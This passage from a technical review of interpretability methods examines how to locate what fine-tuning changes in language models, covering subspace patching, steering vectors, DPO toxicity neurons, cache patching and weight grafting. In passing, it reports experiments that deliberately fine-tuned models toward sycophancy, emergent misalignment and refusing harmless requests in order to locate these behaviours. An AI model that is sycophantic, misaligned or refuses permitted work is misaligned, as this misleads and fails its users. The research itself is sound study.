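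### Whether the disconnected part is a fault

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". The null space of a matrix is the set of directions that it maps to zero. The earlier layers of a network determine the directions in which its states vary, and there is no reason to expect those directions to avoid the null space of the next matrix. If fine-tuning moves a state by $(2,1)$ and later layers read only the second coordinate, then $(2,1)$ still correctly describes the shift, even though the first and larger coordinate has no effect. The presence of a disconnected part, such as that first coordinate, therefore does not prove an error.

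Wu and colleagues' worked example is less convincing. It uses a toy network from the original paper, which turns a number $x$ into the hidden state $(x,0,x)$ and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third. The output is therefore $x$, and the third coordinate obviously carries the signal. Wu and colleagues remove the disconnected part of the direction $(0,0,1)$, which leaves $(0,0.4,0.2)$. When they patch from $x=5$ into $x=1$ with this vector, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8, a fifth of the rise that the original direction produces. The test would therefore reject $(0,0,1)$, a direction that everyone accepts.

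But this vector has length less than one, and the patching formula needs directions of length one. After rescaling, the patched state is $(1,1.6,1.8)$ and the output is 5, the full effect. Rescaling therefore removes the discrepancy. Wu and colleagues mention in a footnote that Makelov and colleagues do rescale, but wrongly claim that this makes the discrepancy larger. The real weakness of the test in this network is that the suspect direction, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, also passes. The output is a single number, so removing the disconnected part of any direction leaves a multiple of $(0,2,1)$ or zero. Makelov and colleagues note that the labels in the toy network are artificial, since rotating the coordinates makes the suspect direction the ordinary one.

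Wu and colleagues also doubt the evidence from GPT-2. The trained MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, although the model gets 91.6% of these sentences right. They read this as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had already pointed out that several components usually contribute to one answer, so a single component can shift the log odds by half without changing the top choice. The gap between 46.7% and −8%, measured in log odds, is hard to dismiss.

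Researchers still disagree about how to interpret an effect of this kind once an experiment has established it. Wu and colleagues would treat it as interesting evidence of latent causal structure, which is reasonable if the goal is to learn what a network could be made to do. But explaining a fine-tune requires knowing what training changed, and training didn't move the dormant direction.

### Why a part can exceed the whole

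Tanyel and Ayvaz replace the argument about null spaces with a comparison of sizes. Let $g$ be the gradient of the score with respect to the state, so that a small change $\delta$ in the state changes the score by about $g^\top\delta$. Let $\Delta$ be the full difference between the two states, and let the columns of $P$ be the chosen directions. Then

$$g^\top\Delta=g^\top PP^\top\Delta+g^\top(I-PP^\top)\Delta.$$

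The left side is the effect of copying the whole state. The terms on the right are the effects of the subspace patch and the complement patch, which copies everything except the chosen directions. To first order, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one patch has a larger effect than copying the whole state exactly when the other moves the score in the opposite direction.

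For example, suppose fine-tuning shifts the state by $\Delta=(10,0)$, the gradient is $g=(0.3,0.4)$ and the patched direction is $(3,1)/\sqrt{10}$.

| Patch | Change in the state | Change in log odds | Share of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | (10, 0) | 3.0 | 100% |
| Chosen direction | (9, 3) | 2.7 + 1.2 = 3.9 | 130% |
| Everything else | (1, −3) | 0.3 − 1.2 = −0.9 | −30% |

Fine-tuning doesn't change the second coordinate, but the patch along the chosen direction raises it by 3 and the complement patch lowers it by 3. The −30% comes from the complement patch undoing the first patch's change, not from a mechanism that opposes the behaviour.

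A real opposing change can give the same percentages. If the shift is $(13,3)$ and the gradient is $(0.3,-0.3)$, copying the first coordinate adds 3.9 to the log odds and copying the second subtracts 0.9. Distinguishing the two cases requires several prompts, because with only one, the choice of coordinates determines which directions count as separate changes. If the two shifts vary independently across prompts, the fine-tuned model really makes two changes, and a share above 100% for one of them is legitimate.

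The excess has a limit that an investigator can calculate before training anything. For one prompt, no single direction can have a first-order effect greater than

$$\tfrac12\left(g^\top\Delta+\|g\|\,\|\Delta\|\right).$$

In the example, this limit is $\tfrac12(3+5)=4$, or 133% of the whole, so the chosen direction was close to the worst case. In general, the limit is $\tfrac12(1+1/\cos\theta)$ times the whole, where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradient and the shift. For tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7° at the readout (the last layer's output at the final position), which gives a limit of about 3.3 times the whole.

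### Changing only the objective

DAS usually comes close to this limit because its standard training objective, cross-entropy, rewards a higher probability for the desired answer even when the patch already matches the effect of the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared cross-entropy with a squared error that penalises a patch for falling short of the total effect or exceeding it. They tested fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and started training from the same random directions for both objectives.

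At the readout, copying the whole state gives exactly the total effect of switching from one input to the other. Some direction could exceed that effect in 1,124 combinations of model and task, and DAS with cross-entropy exceeded it in 1,096 of them. Its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times the total, depending on the model. With squared error instead, the median distance from the total effect was 3%, so most of the excess came from the cross-entropy objective.

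One alternative explanation is that the two inputs differ in a second feature that pulls the answer the other way, which would make the whole-state effect too small. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on tasks where a verb must agree with its subject. The original pairs changed both the noun and its number, as in "senators" and "minister". With new pairs that changed only the number, the DAS effect still exceeded the total effect in all 84 combinations.

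Deeper inside the network, cross-entropy DAS had a larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. In a film review containing the phrase "I cherished it", copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 of a small Qwen model moved the answer by about a tenth of the total effect, while a trained direction at the same place moved it by 86%. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the later attention patterns fixed, the trained direction's effect fell to 9%. The direction had mostly worked by making later positions attend to the verb more, which the real change in the verb's state did not do. Across all sites, fixing the attention patterns removed 58% of the excess of DAS over whole-state patching but left 90% of the whole-state effect.

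Inside the network, the squared error helps only if it has the right target. When the target was the total effect, DAS still exceeded whole-state patching, because most individual sites carry only part of the total. DAS stayed close to the site's own whole-state effect when that was the target instead. The problem can arise even without training. The summed effect of a direction halfway between the average shift and the average gradient was 2.11 times that of the whole state, compared with 0.88 times for the average shift alone. Like the average shift, SVD of the state differences ignores the output and so has no built-in tendency to overshoot, but keeping only the singular vectors that raise the score would bring the problem back.

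### When the weights differ as well

The theorem concerns two inputs to one model. For a base and a fine-tuned model, let $F_{\text{base}}(h)$ and $F_{\text{ft}}(h)$ be the scores that the two models' later layers produce from the states $h$ at every position of one layer. The total change is

$$F_{\text{ft}}(h_{\text{ft}})-F_{\text{base}}(h_{\text{base}})=\big[F_{\text{base}}(h_{\text{ft}})-F_{\text{base}}(h_{\text{base}})\big]+\big[F_{\text{ft}}(h_{\text{ft}})-F_{\text{base}}(h_{\text{ft}})\big].$$

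The first bracket is the effect of whole-state patching, and the second is the effect of the fine-tuned weights after the site. Additivity still holds, because the derivation uses only the base model's later layers and the difference between the states, regardless of what produced it. But the whole-state effect may now differ from the total effect, as the nested interventions showed. The approximation may also be less accurate. Tanyel and Ayvaz cancel the second-order terms by averaging each pair of inputs with its reverse at the readout, but reversing a patch between two models sends the states through different weights, so those terms may not cancel.

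A recovered effect can be too high even if it only matches the full change from fine-tuning. Suppose that change is 4. Patching the whole state at one layer gives 2.8, or 70% of it, and later weights that the patch doesn't touch account for the other 1.2. An investigator who trains DAS to reproduce the fine-tuned model's answers trains it to reach 4. If this succeeds, DAS appears to recover 100% of the change and leave nothing unrecovered. However, its effect is 143% of the whole-state patch's effect, and on the same scale the complement patch should give about −43%. The training target should therefore be 2.8 rather than 4.

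Tanyel and Ayvaz took all their measurements on pairs of inputs to pretrained models, so the typical size of the excess between a base and a fine-tuned model is unknown. There is some reason to expect it to be large, since fine-tuning changes many things at once, and much of the change may lie at a wide angle to the direction that affects any one behaviour.

### Parasite features

Comparing sizes doesn't show whether the network uses the patched directions together. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes patches that join two directions which the network may use, but not with each other. One direction separates the inputs by some feature, and the other steers the output. Linking them makes the feature appear to control the output. Makelov's illusion is a special case in which the first direction has no effect and the second is normally inactive.

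To show how easily a trained patch can produce an effect that doesn't belong to the network, Sutter and colleagues trained one in Pythia-1b for a made-up English rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. All the subjects were singular. Copying the "gender" coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man made plural verbs more likely, although nothing suggests that the model connects gender with verb number.

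Their patches are slightly more flexible than ordinary DAS because they can also stretch and skew two of the state's coordinates after rotating it. An ordinary patch can turn a difference of 2 along one direction into a movement of at most 1 along a direction at right angles to it. Stretching removes that limit. Ordinary rotations had some effect on the gender task but worked less well, and Sutter and colleagues prove that rotations can also produce parasite features under stricter conditions. The problem can arise without the nonlinear maps that earlier critics warned about.

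The second case is a more serious warning, because the hypothesis was plausible. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might store whether to carry the one. Sutter and colleagues found a patch that seems to change this variable, turning 91 into 81 when it copies "no carry" from another sum. They then moved the state across the whole plane of the two coordinates and recorded the answers. Sums with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, but the answer changed by ten along the other. The original sums all lay in a middle region where the answer didn't change. In a control task with verb agreement, singular and plural prompts lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, as expected if the model uses the direction.

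Removing the plane lowered accuracy on the sums from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.1% on average, so the model barely depends on the plane. But other components can compensate for a removal, as Sutter and colleagues acknowledge, which makes the map of the plane stronger evidence than the removal result.

Comparisons between a base and a fine-tuned model seem especially prone to this problem. Fine-tuning often shifts the states in the same way for all prompts, perhaps because the training data had a particular style, and that shift separates the two models perfectly. DAS could link this shift to any direction in the base model that can produce the behaviour. One possible control is to fine-tune another copy of the base model on harmless data in the same style. If the trained directions also produce the behaviour when the states are copied from that model, they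 depend on the style and not on what taught the behaviour.

### Patched states outside the normal range

All of these effects depend on putting the network into states it doesn't normally reach. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that patching part of a state tends to produce such states. Suppose a network's states fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from $(1,0)$ and the second from $(0,1)$ gives $(1,1)$, which lies outside the disc at a distance of 1.41 from the centre. With enough patches, this happens for any shape except a box aligned with the patched coordinates. In real models, Grant and colleagues tested patching with average differences, with sparse autoencoders (networks that break a state into many features) and with a version of DAS. All three methods produced states that lay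 further from the natural states than natural states lie from one another.

A departure from the normal range of activations doesn't affect the output if it lies in directions that have no effect on later layers. Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use, or if it changes behaviour in contexts that the experiment didn't test. A departure that is harmless for a claim about the output can still be misleading for a claim about one layer's computation.

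An investigator should compare the patched states with natural ones along the directions that the score is most sensitive to, because checking only the length of the state isn't enough. An ordinary subspace patch never moves a state further than copying the whole state would, so the patched state's length can look normal when its position does not. In the example with the 130% share, the patch moved the state by $(9,3)$, which is shorter than the full shift of $(10,0)$, but it changed the second coordinate, which is zero in both models.

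When states are patched from the fine-tuned model into the base model, even a whole-state patch gives the base model's later layers states that they may never have received. The whole-state patch is still the right reference for the size of an effect, because the fine-tuned model produces those states. But its effect can include a response that the fine-tuned model's own later layers wouldn't give. For trained patches, Grant and colleagues offer a partial remedy by adding a training term that keeps the patched states closer to natural ones. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, this term reduced the departure from natural states without lowering the patch's accuracy, so the accuracy didn't depend on the full departure.

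### Several directions with the same effect

Even a patch of the right size may not identify a unique direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) apply the null-space argument to steering in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. If the matrix $J$ gives the sensitivity of the logits to the state, adding a vector $v$ to the state changes the logits by about $Jv$. Adding any $v_0$ with $Jv_0=0$ to $v$ leaves $Jv$ unchanged. Behaviour alone therefore can't show whether $v$ or $v+v_0$ is the model's own direction.

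The proof holds only where the linear approximation does, and $J$ varies from prompt to prompt, so $v_0$ has to be invisible on all of them. To test the idea, Venkatesh and Kurapath steered two models for five traits, including formality and truthfulness, and added random vectors at right angles to the original. The average difference in trait scores was 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, which is small by the usual convention. But the random vectors had length one. Adding such a vector to a steering vector of length 10, for example, would turn it by less than 6°, so we would expect little change.

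In a more telling test, they compared average-difference vectors with vectors from a principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variance. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores differed by at most about 0.25 standard deviations. This is good evidence that the vector for a trait is not unique, but only for traits that both vectors clearly changed, since two vectors with no effect would also produce matching scores.

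Non-uniqueness is mainly a problem for trained directions, because the average difference between the two models has only one value for a given set of prompts. So when two subspaces recover the same share of the effect, the one that accounts for more of the measured shift is the better candidate for what training changed.

### Effects that don't transfer

Combining several kinds of evidence helps less than one might expect. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) examined attention heads in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on tasks such as adding and subtracting clock times. In Qwen, removing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 on these tasks and by at most 0.486 on others. A simple classifier could identify the type of task from the selected heads. Restoring the leading head's normal activity while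 the model processed the prompt reversed 82% of the damage.

Quirke then copied the heads' activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt, which raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209. Copying activity from a prompt that asked for the same operation as the target raised it more, by 1.338. The heads therefore carried general information about the source prompt and nothing specific to addition, although the earlier results would usually support a claim that they encode which operation to perform.

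Quirke ran the full set of controls on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and the transfer method recovered a known movable state in just one of three small test networks. The study therefore doesn't rule out such heads, but it does show that a component can be necessary, readable and repairable without carrying what the researcher thought it carried.

An ordinary patch between a base and a fine-tuned model resembles Quirke's repair test, because both runs use the same prompt. If a fine-tune taught a general disposition, such as answering in German, patching the chosen coordinates should also recover the effect when their values come from the fine-tuned model's run on a different prompt. The base model's values from that other prompt make a good control, since they reflect the same context but not the fine-tuning.

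### A checklist

1. **Whole-state reference.** Copy the whole state at the same site and divide the subspace's effect by the result, with an interval over prompts. If the ratio is clearly above one, report the whole-state share as what the site supplies.
2. **Complement patch.** Copy everything except the chosen directions. A negative effect means that the directions overshoot or that something real opposes them, and a large positive one means that they leave out part of the behaviour. If the two effects don't add up to the whole, the first-order argument doesn't hold at this site.
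3. **Random subspace.** Match the rank and the size of the change. For trained directions, an untrained control is too weak, because DAS can find effects even in networks with random weights. Train the control in the same way, on states from a fine-tune without the behaviour.
4. **Held-out prompts.** Use new wording as well as new examples, and include prompts on which fine-tuning didn't change the behaviour. New examples alone won't expose a shift that all prompts share: on held-out prompts in one set of tasks, Tanyel and Ayvaz still found an excess in 223 of 224 cases.
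5. **Natural-sized shifts.** Apply the shift at the size that fine-tuning gave it, and check that the patched coordinates fall within the range of the base and fine-tuned models' own states.

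## Searching other neurons, layers and token positions

A subspace patch can pass all of these checks and still leave much of the behaviour unrecovered. The whole-state patch at the same site divides the missing share into two parts:

$$1-R_{\text{subspace}}=\underbrace{(R_{\text{whole}}-R_{\text{subspace}})}_{\text{left out at this site}}+\underbrace{(1-R_{\text{whole}})}_{\text{not supplied by this site}}$$

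In the invented sequence of nested interventions, patching 16 directions recovered 60% of the behaviour, and patching the whole state at the same site recovered 70%. Ten of the 40 missing points come from the part of the state that the 16 directions leave out. The other 30 must come from other token positions or from fine-tuned weights that act after the site. The whole-state patch copies every number at the site, including everything that earlier layers at that position contributed, so neither those layers nor the way the site encodes information can explain the 30 points.

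This inference applies to only one site. The network could encode the missing information nonlinearly at another position, and the split between 10 and 30 can change when the patch covers more positions. "Weights that act after the site" also includes the case where the base model receives the right information but its later layers never learned to use it.

### Widening the patch

The input to a chat model often begins with a system prompt, which gives standing instructions before the user's text. A chat template also adds fixed tokens that mark where each turn begins and ends. These positions are easy to overlook, so the search should include them.

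1. **Neurons and heads.** If the patch covers selected neurons or attention heads, add more in groups of increasing size until it covers the full output of the MLP or attention layer. Compare each group with a random group of equal size.
2. **Positions.** Keep the layer fixed and patch every position. Then patch the system prompt, the user's text, the template tokens, the last token of the prompt and the generated answer separately.
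3. **Layers.** Patch every position of one layer, and repeat this for each layer from the bottom up. Suppose the recovered share is 15% at layer 12 and 80% at layer 16. Most of the weight changes that matter then lie between these layers, at least when the investigator adds layers in this order.
4. **Weights.** Use the fine-tuned weights at the suspected places and let them work on the states that the base model has produced.
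5. **The reverse direction.** Put base states or weights into the fine-tuned model at the same places, to find out whether it relies on them.

The aim is to find the smallest set of places that is enough.

### How DPO reduces toxicity

The DPO experiments mentioned at the start of the opening section show what can happen when a search stops at a few neurons. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons,

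$$\mathrm{MLP}(h)=\sum_i m_iv_i,$$

where $v_i$ is a fixed vector and $m_i$ is the neuron's activation, which depends on the input. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, trained a probe on GPT-2 Medium to separate toxic from non-toxic comments, which it did with 94% accuracy. They then looked for neurons whose vectors $v_i$ pointed most nearly along the probe's direction $w$. Several of these vectors made swear words and insults more likely.

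DPO lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 while barely changing any of the weights. The toxic neurons kept their vectors but had lower activations. Lee and colleagues concluded that the model keeps its ability to produce toxic text, and that DPO learns an offset, spread over the layers, that moves the state away from the regions where these neurons become active.

A fall in a neuron's activation doesn't show how much of the fall in toxicity it causes. Yang and colleagues measured this by patching. They set the 256 neurons most closely aligned with the toxicity probe to their average activations after DPO. This recovered 24% of the reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, the model in the earlier study, but only 16% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B. The lower activations of the toxic neurons therefore explain only a small part of the effect. The other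 part of the earlier account, an offset spread over the layers, fits the new results better.

Yang and colleagues then widened the patch to every MLP neuron whose change lowered the state's projection onto $w$. They sorted these neurons into four groups, according to whether $v_i$ points towards or away from toxicity and whether the neuron's activation was positive or negative before DPO. (The activation functions in these models allow small negative values.) In this invented example, each of the four neurons lowers the projection by the same amount:

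| Neuron | $v_i^\top w$ | Activation before | Activation after | Change in projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, positive | 1 | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| Toxic, negative | 1 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| Anti-toxic, positive | −1 | 0.30 | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Anti-toxic, negative | −1 | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.02 |

The total is −0.08, and nothing about any single neuron stands out. In Llama-3.1-8B, the four groups contain about 239,000 neurons. Adding the groups one at a time gave these toxicity scores, from which the recovered shares follow:

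| Neurons patched in Llama-3.1-8B | Toxicity score | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 0% |
| The 256 most toxic-aligned | 0.488 | 3% |
| Toxic, positive | 0.488 | 3% |
| The same, plus anti-toxic, negative | 0.465 | 12% |
| The same, plus toxic, negative | 0.391 | 41% |
| All four groups | 0.278 | 85% |
| DPO model | 0.241 | 100% |

The first group has about 61,000 neurons, and patching it did no more than patching the 256 neurons. Each group holds roughly a quarter of the neurons and contributes a similar amount to the fall in projection, but the groups add 3, 9, 29 and 44 points to the recovered share. These gains may be uneven because the models always chose the most likely next token, so a small change in the token probabilities doesn't affect the output until a different token becomes the most likely. The groups may also interact.

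Patching all four groups recovered 94% of the reduction in Gemma, 117% in Mistral and 121% in GPT-2. The patch therefore falls short of the full reduction in Llama and, slightly, in Gemma, and overshoots it in the other two. It also did some damage that DPO largely avoided. In Llama, a measure of overlap between the model's continuations of Wikipedia sentences and the real ones fell from 0.225 to 0.207 with the patch but only to 0.221 with DPO.

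The match is less impressive than it looks because the groups include only neurons whose change lowered the projection. They leave out the large minority that changed in the opposite direction, and patching those neurons raised the toxicity score to 0.536 in Llama and 0.686 in Gemma. If the effects of the two sets were additive, patching all MLP neurons would recover 70% of DPO's effect in Llama and only 12% in Gemma. Effects this large probably aren't additive, so the direct test would be to patch every MLP neuron at once.

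It would also help to run the same procedure on a fine-tune that had nothing to do with toxicity, as a second control. Yang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how far a neuron's activation shifted and how closely the neuron aligned with toxicity, and they describe the shifts as largely random. About half of any set of random shifts will lower the projection, so patching that half could reduce toxicity even if the shifts came from an unrelated fine-tune. The control would show how large this effect is.

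### One direction spread over many neurons

The toxicity results don't require a nonlinear explanation. Since DPO left the vectors $v_i$ almost unchanged, the change in an MLP's projection onto $w$ is approximately

$$\sum_i \Delta m_i\,(v_i^\top w),$$

where $\Delta m_i$ is the change in activation. This is a distributed but linear change of the kind that the opening section described, so a patch along $w$ can capture all of it.

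Steering along the probe's direction supports this. Yang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of $w$ from the last layer's state at every token. This achieved 50% of DPO's reduction in Mistral, 63% in Llama, 70% in GPT-2 and 94% in Gemma, far more than the 256 neurons did. They also changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, each in the direction that lowers toxicity. This reduced Llama's score to 0.241, the same as after DPO, without using any information from the DPO model.

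The two interventions show that small changes along one direction are enough to reduce toxicity this much. They don't measure what DPO did, because the researchers chose the strengths, but the patching results make it plausible that DPO works in a similar way.

Toxicity may have more than one direction. Yang and colleagues applied SVD to the vectors of 128 toxic neurons in GPT-2, and the top three components corresponded to strong swear words, milder insults and sexual terms. About three quarters of the model's neurons aligned positively with at least one of these components and negatively with another. The probe's direction therefore probably summarizes several kinds of toxicity. A patch with a few more directions could still represent these kinds linearly.

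### Copying every earlier position

In an ordinary transformer, earlier tokens influence later ones only through the KV cache. Copying the fine-tuned model's entire cache into the base model therefore has the same effect as patching the full state at every earlier position and every layer. If the base model still doesn't show the behaviour, the cause must be the fine-tuned weights that process the current token.

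Loos and Eberle used this to locate 12 behaviours in LoRA fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Four were conventions: answering in German, writing in lower case, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when told to give only the answer. Four were dispositions: sycophancy, measured as agreement with false claims about geography, and three forms of misalignment, which followed training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports. The other four were capabilities: extracting records as JSON, turning requests into structured commands, and transcribing the pronunciation of Georgian and Hungarian words.

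Loos and Eberle patched the cache with patches of three sizes. The smallest covered the prompt except for its last token, the next covered the whole prompt, and the largest also covered every token of the answer as the model wrote it. Larger patches had equal or larger effects. They group the behaviours by whether the fine-tuned cache is sufficient to produce them and whether the fine-tuned model relies on it.

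| | Fine-tuned model relies on its cache | Fine-tuned model doesn't rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cache is sufficient** | German, lower case, refusal, step-by-step reasoning (Qwen), misalignment, sycophancy | Step-by-step reasoning (Llama) |
| **Cache is insufficient** | Misalignment (Qwen, without the last prompt token) | JSON, structured commands, both pronunciation tasks |

Most behaviours fall in the top-left or bottom-right cell. The fine-tuned model computes conventions and dispositions largely while processing the prompt, and capabilities largely while generating the answer. Behaviours in the bottom-left cell depend on an interaction, because they need the cache and the weights together.

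The table simplifies the results. Qwen2.5 wrote in lower case only about 48% of the time with the fine-tuned cache, and the reverse patch also changed that behaviour only partially. Sycophancy depended on the larger patches. The pronunciation tasks transferred partially. Llama already reasoned step by step fairly often before fine-tuning, which may explain why it still did so with the base model's cache.

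Scoring may exaggerate the difference between capabilities and the rest, because a JSON answer counted as correct only if every field was right. Suppose a record has five fields and a patch raises accuracy on each from 20% to 70%. If errors in different fields are independent, the share of perfect records rises from almost nothing to only 17%. Strict scoring alone probably doesn't explain the gap, since the reported JSON transfer was 0% in some settings, but scoring each field separately would show whether the cache carries part of the skill.

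The result also doesn't rule out that a cache can carry a capability. Loos and Eberle cite work in which researchers trained cache entries directly and matched the accuracy of fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. By contrast, the base model can already write German or lower-case text when prompted, so an ordinary fine-tune may only need to write the equivalent of an instruction into the cache to produce such a convention. The base model's own weights can then generate the text.

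### A few pivotal tokens

To find out which positions mattered, Loos and Eberle extended the patch one token at a time and measured whether the next-token predictions were closer to those of the base or the fine-tuned model. In Qwen2.5, the predictions for several behaviours moved quickly towards those of the fine-tuned model while the patch was still within the system prompt, especially at template tokens and at the model's own name. Extending the patch through the user's text usually added little to this shift. Extending it through the template tokens just before the answer added a moderate amount for most conventions and a large amount for dispositions.

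Qwen3.5 has no system prompt, and almost all of the change came from the nine template tokens between the user's text and the answer. Copying the fine-tuned model's cache into the base model up to the end of the user's text gave scores of only 0.02 to 0.17 for conventions and dispositions, where 0 is the base model and 1 is the fine-tuned model.

Loos and Eberle suggest that fine-tuning writes the behaviour into the positions of these tokens because they are the same in every training example, whereas the user's text varies. They also describe work by Zhao and colleagues, who restored alignment in misaligned fine-tunes by copying in the base model's cache for all positions before the user's query. Patching only the user's question could therefore miss nearly all of such a behaviour, however many directions the patch includes.

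The order of patching makes the results harder to interpret. If the system prompt and the final template tokens each carried enough information to produce the behaviour, patching from the beginning would make the system prompt appear solely responsible. Patching each group of tokens alone would reveal this duplication.

### How the training recipe moves a behaviour

Where a behaviour is located can depend on how the model was fine-tuned. A higher LoRA learning rate can make a fine-tuned model largely independent of its own cache, as the German example in the section on measurement showed. The same happened with refusal of harmless requests, which survived in 100% of answers at ten times the learning rate used for the table.

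Full fine-tuning reached the same point at lower learning rates than LoRA. When Loos and Eberle trained every weight of Qwen2.5 to answer in German, the model still answered in German with the base model's cache 0% of the time at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, 60–62% at $10^{-5}$ and 97% at $3\cdot10^{-5}$. Multiplying the learning rates for full fine-tuning by 7.7 made its curve nearly match the one for LoRA. Updating only the matrices that LoRA normally changes, but without the limit on rank, gave much the same curve as full fine-tuning. The difference therefore comes from the higher rank of the update, not from training more parts of the network.

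At the highest learning rates, the fully fine-tuned model's cache also became less effective in the base model. With that cache, the base model answered in German 72% of the time at $2\cdot10^{-5}$ and 21% at $3\cdot10^{-5}$, while the fine-tuned model itself did so at least 97% of the time. At the highest rate, the convention depends mostly on the weights that write the answer, whereas a gentle LoRA fine-tune stores it mainly in the cache.

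LoRA rank also affects some of the results. At the default learning rate, German disappeared on the base model's cache at every rank from 1 to 512. At five times that rate, it persisted 10–17% of the time at ranks up to 8 and 65% of the time at rank 512. Forward transfer was 68–70% at rank 1 and 94–99% at rank 16 and above.

This affects any attempt to remove a behaviour through the cache. Running a misaligned fine-tune on the base model's prompt cache reduced misaligned answers from 5–8% to at most 2% even after full fine-tuning, but sycophancy remained at 45–80% in the fully fine-tuned models, compared with 9–24% in the LoRA models. The same intervention can also remove behaviour that developers want to keep. Loos and Eberle cite Lin and colleagues, who gave instruction-tuned models the cache of their base models and found that most became more harmful.

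### Tracing an improvement through attention heads

Cross-model patching can also narrow the search to particular components. In the box-tracking study, Prakash and colleagues found that Llama-7B uses a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. One group gathers information about the structure of the text, two detect and pass on the position of the correct object, and the fourth uses that position to fetch the object.

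Prakash and colleagues then ran only these 72 heads in Goat-7B, the version fine-tuned on arithmetic, and replaced every other head's output with its average. Accuracy was 73%, which they report as 89% of the full Goat model's 82%. But Llama-7B already scored 66%, so the circuit kept only 7 of the 16 points that fine-tuning had added, or 44% of the improvement. In a version trained without LoRA, it kept 6 of 16 points. A new search in the fine-tuned models found circuits of 175 heads that roughly contained the original one. The extra heads perform the same functions, so fine-tuning appears to have brought more heads into an existing mechanism.

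As the opening section described, copying the fetching heads' outputs from Goat-7B into Llama-7B recovered the full gain. Copying the outputs of the heads that transmit positions also produced a large gain. These effects overlap because the fetching heads in Goat-7B were already receiving better information about position. The full recovery therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning improved the fetching heads' own weights. The same problem affects Chaudhury's claim that preference training is concentrated in the middle layers.

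### Grafting weights at chosen tokens

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, avoid this problem by copying weights instead of states. Their method runs the base model but switches to fine-tuned weights for chosen components at chosen tokens. The grafted weights act on the states produced in that run, so they can't bring in results that the fine-tuned model computed elsewhere. If the behaviour appears, those weights at those tokens were enough to produce it.

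The method was applied to four small models (Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 1.1 2B, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-2 XL) after they had been taught made-up facts about which actors had appeared together in films. The models had to complete sentences such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with". An answer counted as correct if the right name was among the five most likely next tokens.

Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token before the answer recovered nearly full accuracy. Using them everywhere except those positions gave close to zero accuracy. Nief and colleagues call the contribution at the name "enrichment", because the model adds the fact to the actor's representation as it processes the name. They call the contribution at the last token "recall", because the model can retrieve the fact there even when base weights have processed the name. In some models and sentences,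 one of the two was enough.

For a one-token answer, grafting at every position except the last is the same as patching the prompt's cache without its last token. In three of the four models, this gave almost no correct answers. New facts in those models, like the capabilities in the cache experiments, therefore need fine-tuned weights at the point where the model produces the answer. GPT-2 XL did much better, so it can pass more of the fact forward from earlier positions.

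Nief and colleagues also separated the weights that hold a fact from those that hold the form of the task. They used the reversal curse, a known limitation in which a model trained on the statement that Tom Cruise starred with Josh Hartnett often can't answer when the question starts with Hartnett. One model's training data gave each pair of actors in only one order, so the model learned the task but not the reversed facts. Another model's data gave both orders. The researchers grafted weights from the second model into the first at the last token.

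In Gemma and Llama, the MLPs and attention output matrices in the last quarter of the layers recovered most of the missing accuracy. The other attention weights made little difference, as long as they came from a model that had learned the task. An activation patch at the last token would have combined the effects of all these weights with any information carried over from earlier positions.

The top-five score is a lenient measure of partial results. In one sampled case with fine-tuned weights at only the last token, Gemma gave the correct name a probability of 0.8% and a wrong name 90%, and the answer still counted as correct. The enrichment and recall pathways looked weaker when fewer guesses counted. Grafting sometimes led the models to favour common words such as "the", so some failures may reflect general disruption from mixing weights rather than a missing fact.

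Nief and colleagues also tested the two main positions on less artificial text. After training Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films, with paraphrases, they again recovered nearly all of its accuracy from the name and the last token together, although each was weaker alone. Each was also weaker when training on the made-up facts used a tenth of the learning rate, no weight decay and some general text mixed in. This resembles the cache results, where higher learning rates made the fine-tuned model less dependent on any one source of the behaviour, but the difference can't be attributed to the learning rate alone because all three changes were made together.

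## Testing for interactions between parts of the change

A search that adds one neuron, layer or position at a time can miss parts of the change that work only together, because each part has no effect when tested alone.

### The two-by-two design

The simplest test splits the network into early and late layers and runs all four combinations of base and fine-tuned halves. Write $B_{10}$ for the score with fine-tuned early layers and base late layers, $B_{01}$ for the reverse, and $B_{00}$ and $B_{11}$ for the base and fine-tuned models. The interaction is

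$$I=B_{11}-B_{10}-B_{01}+B_{00}.$$

This is the effect of swapping in the fine-tuned late layers when the early layers are also fine-tuned, minus the effect of the same swap when they are not. Here are two invented examples in log odds:

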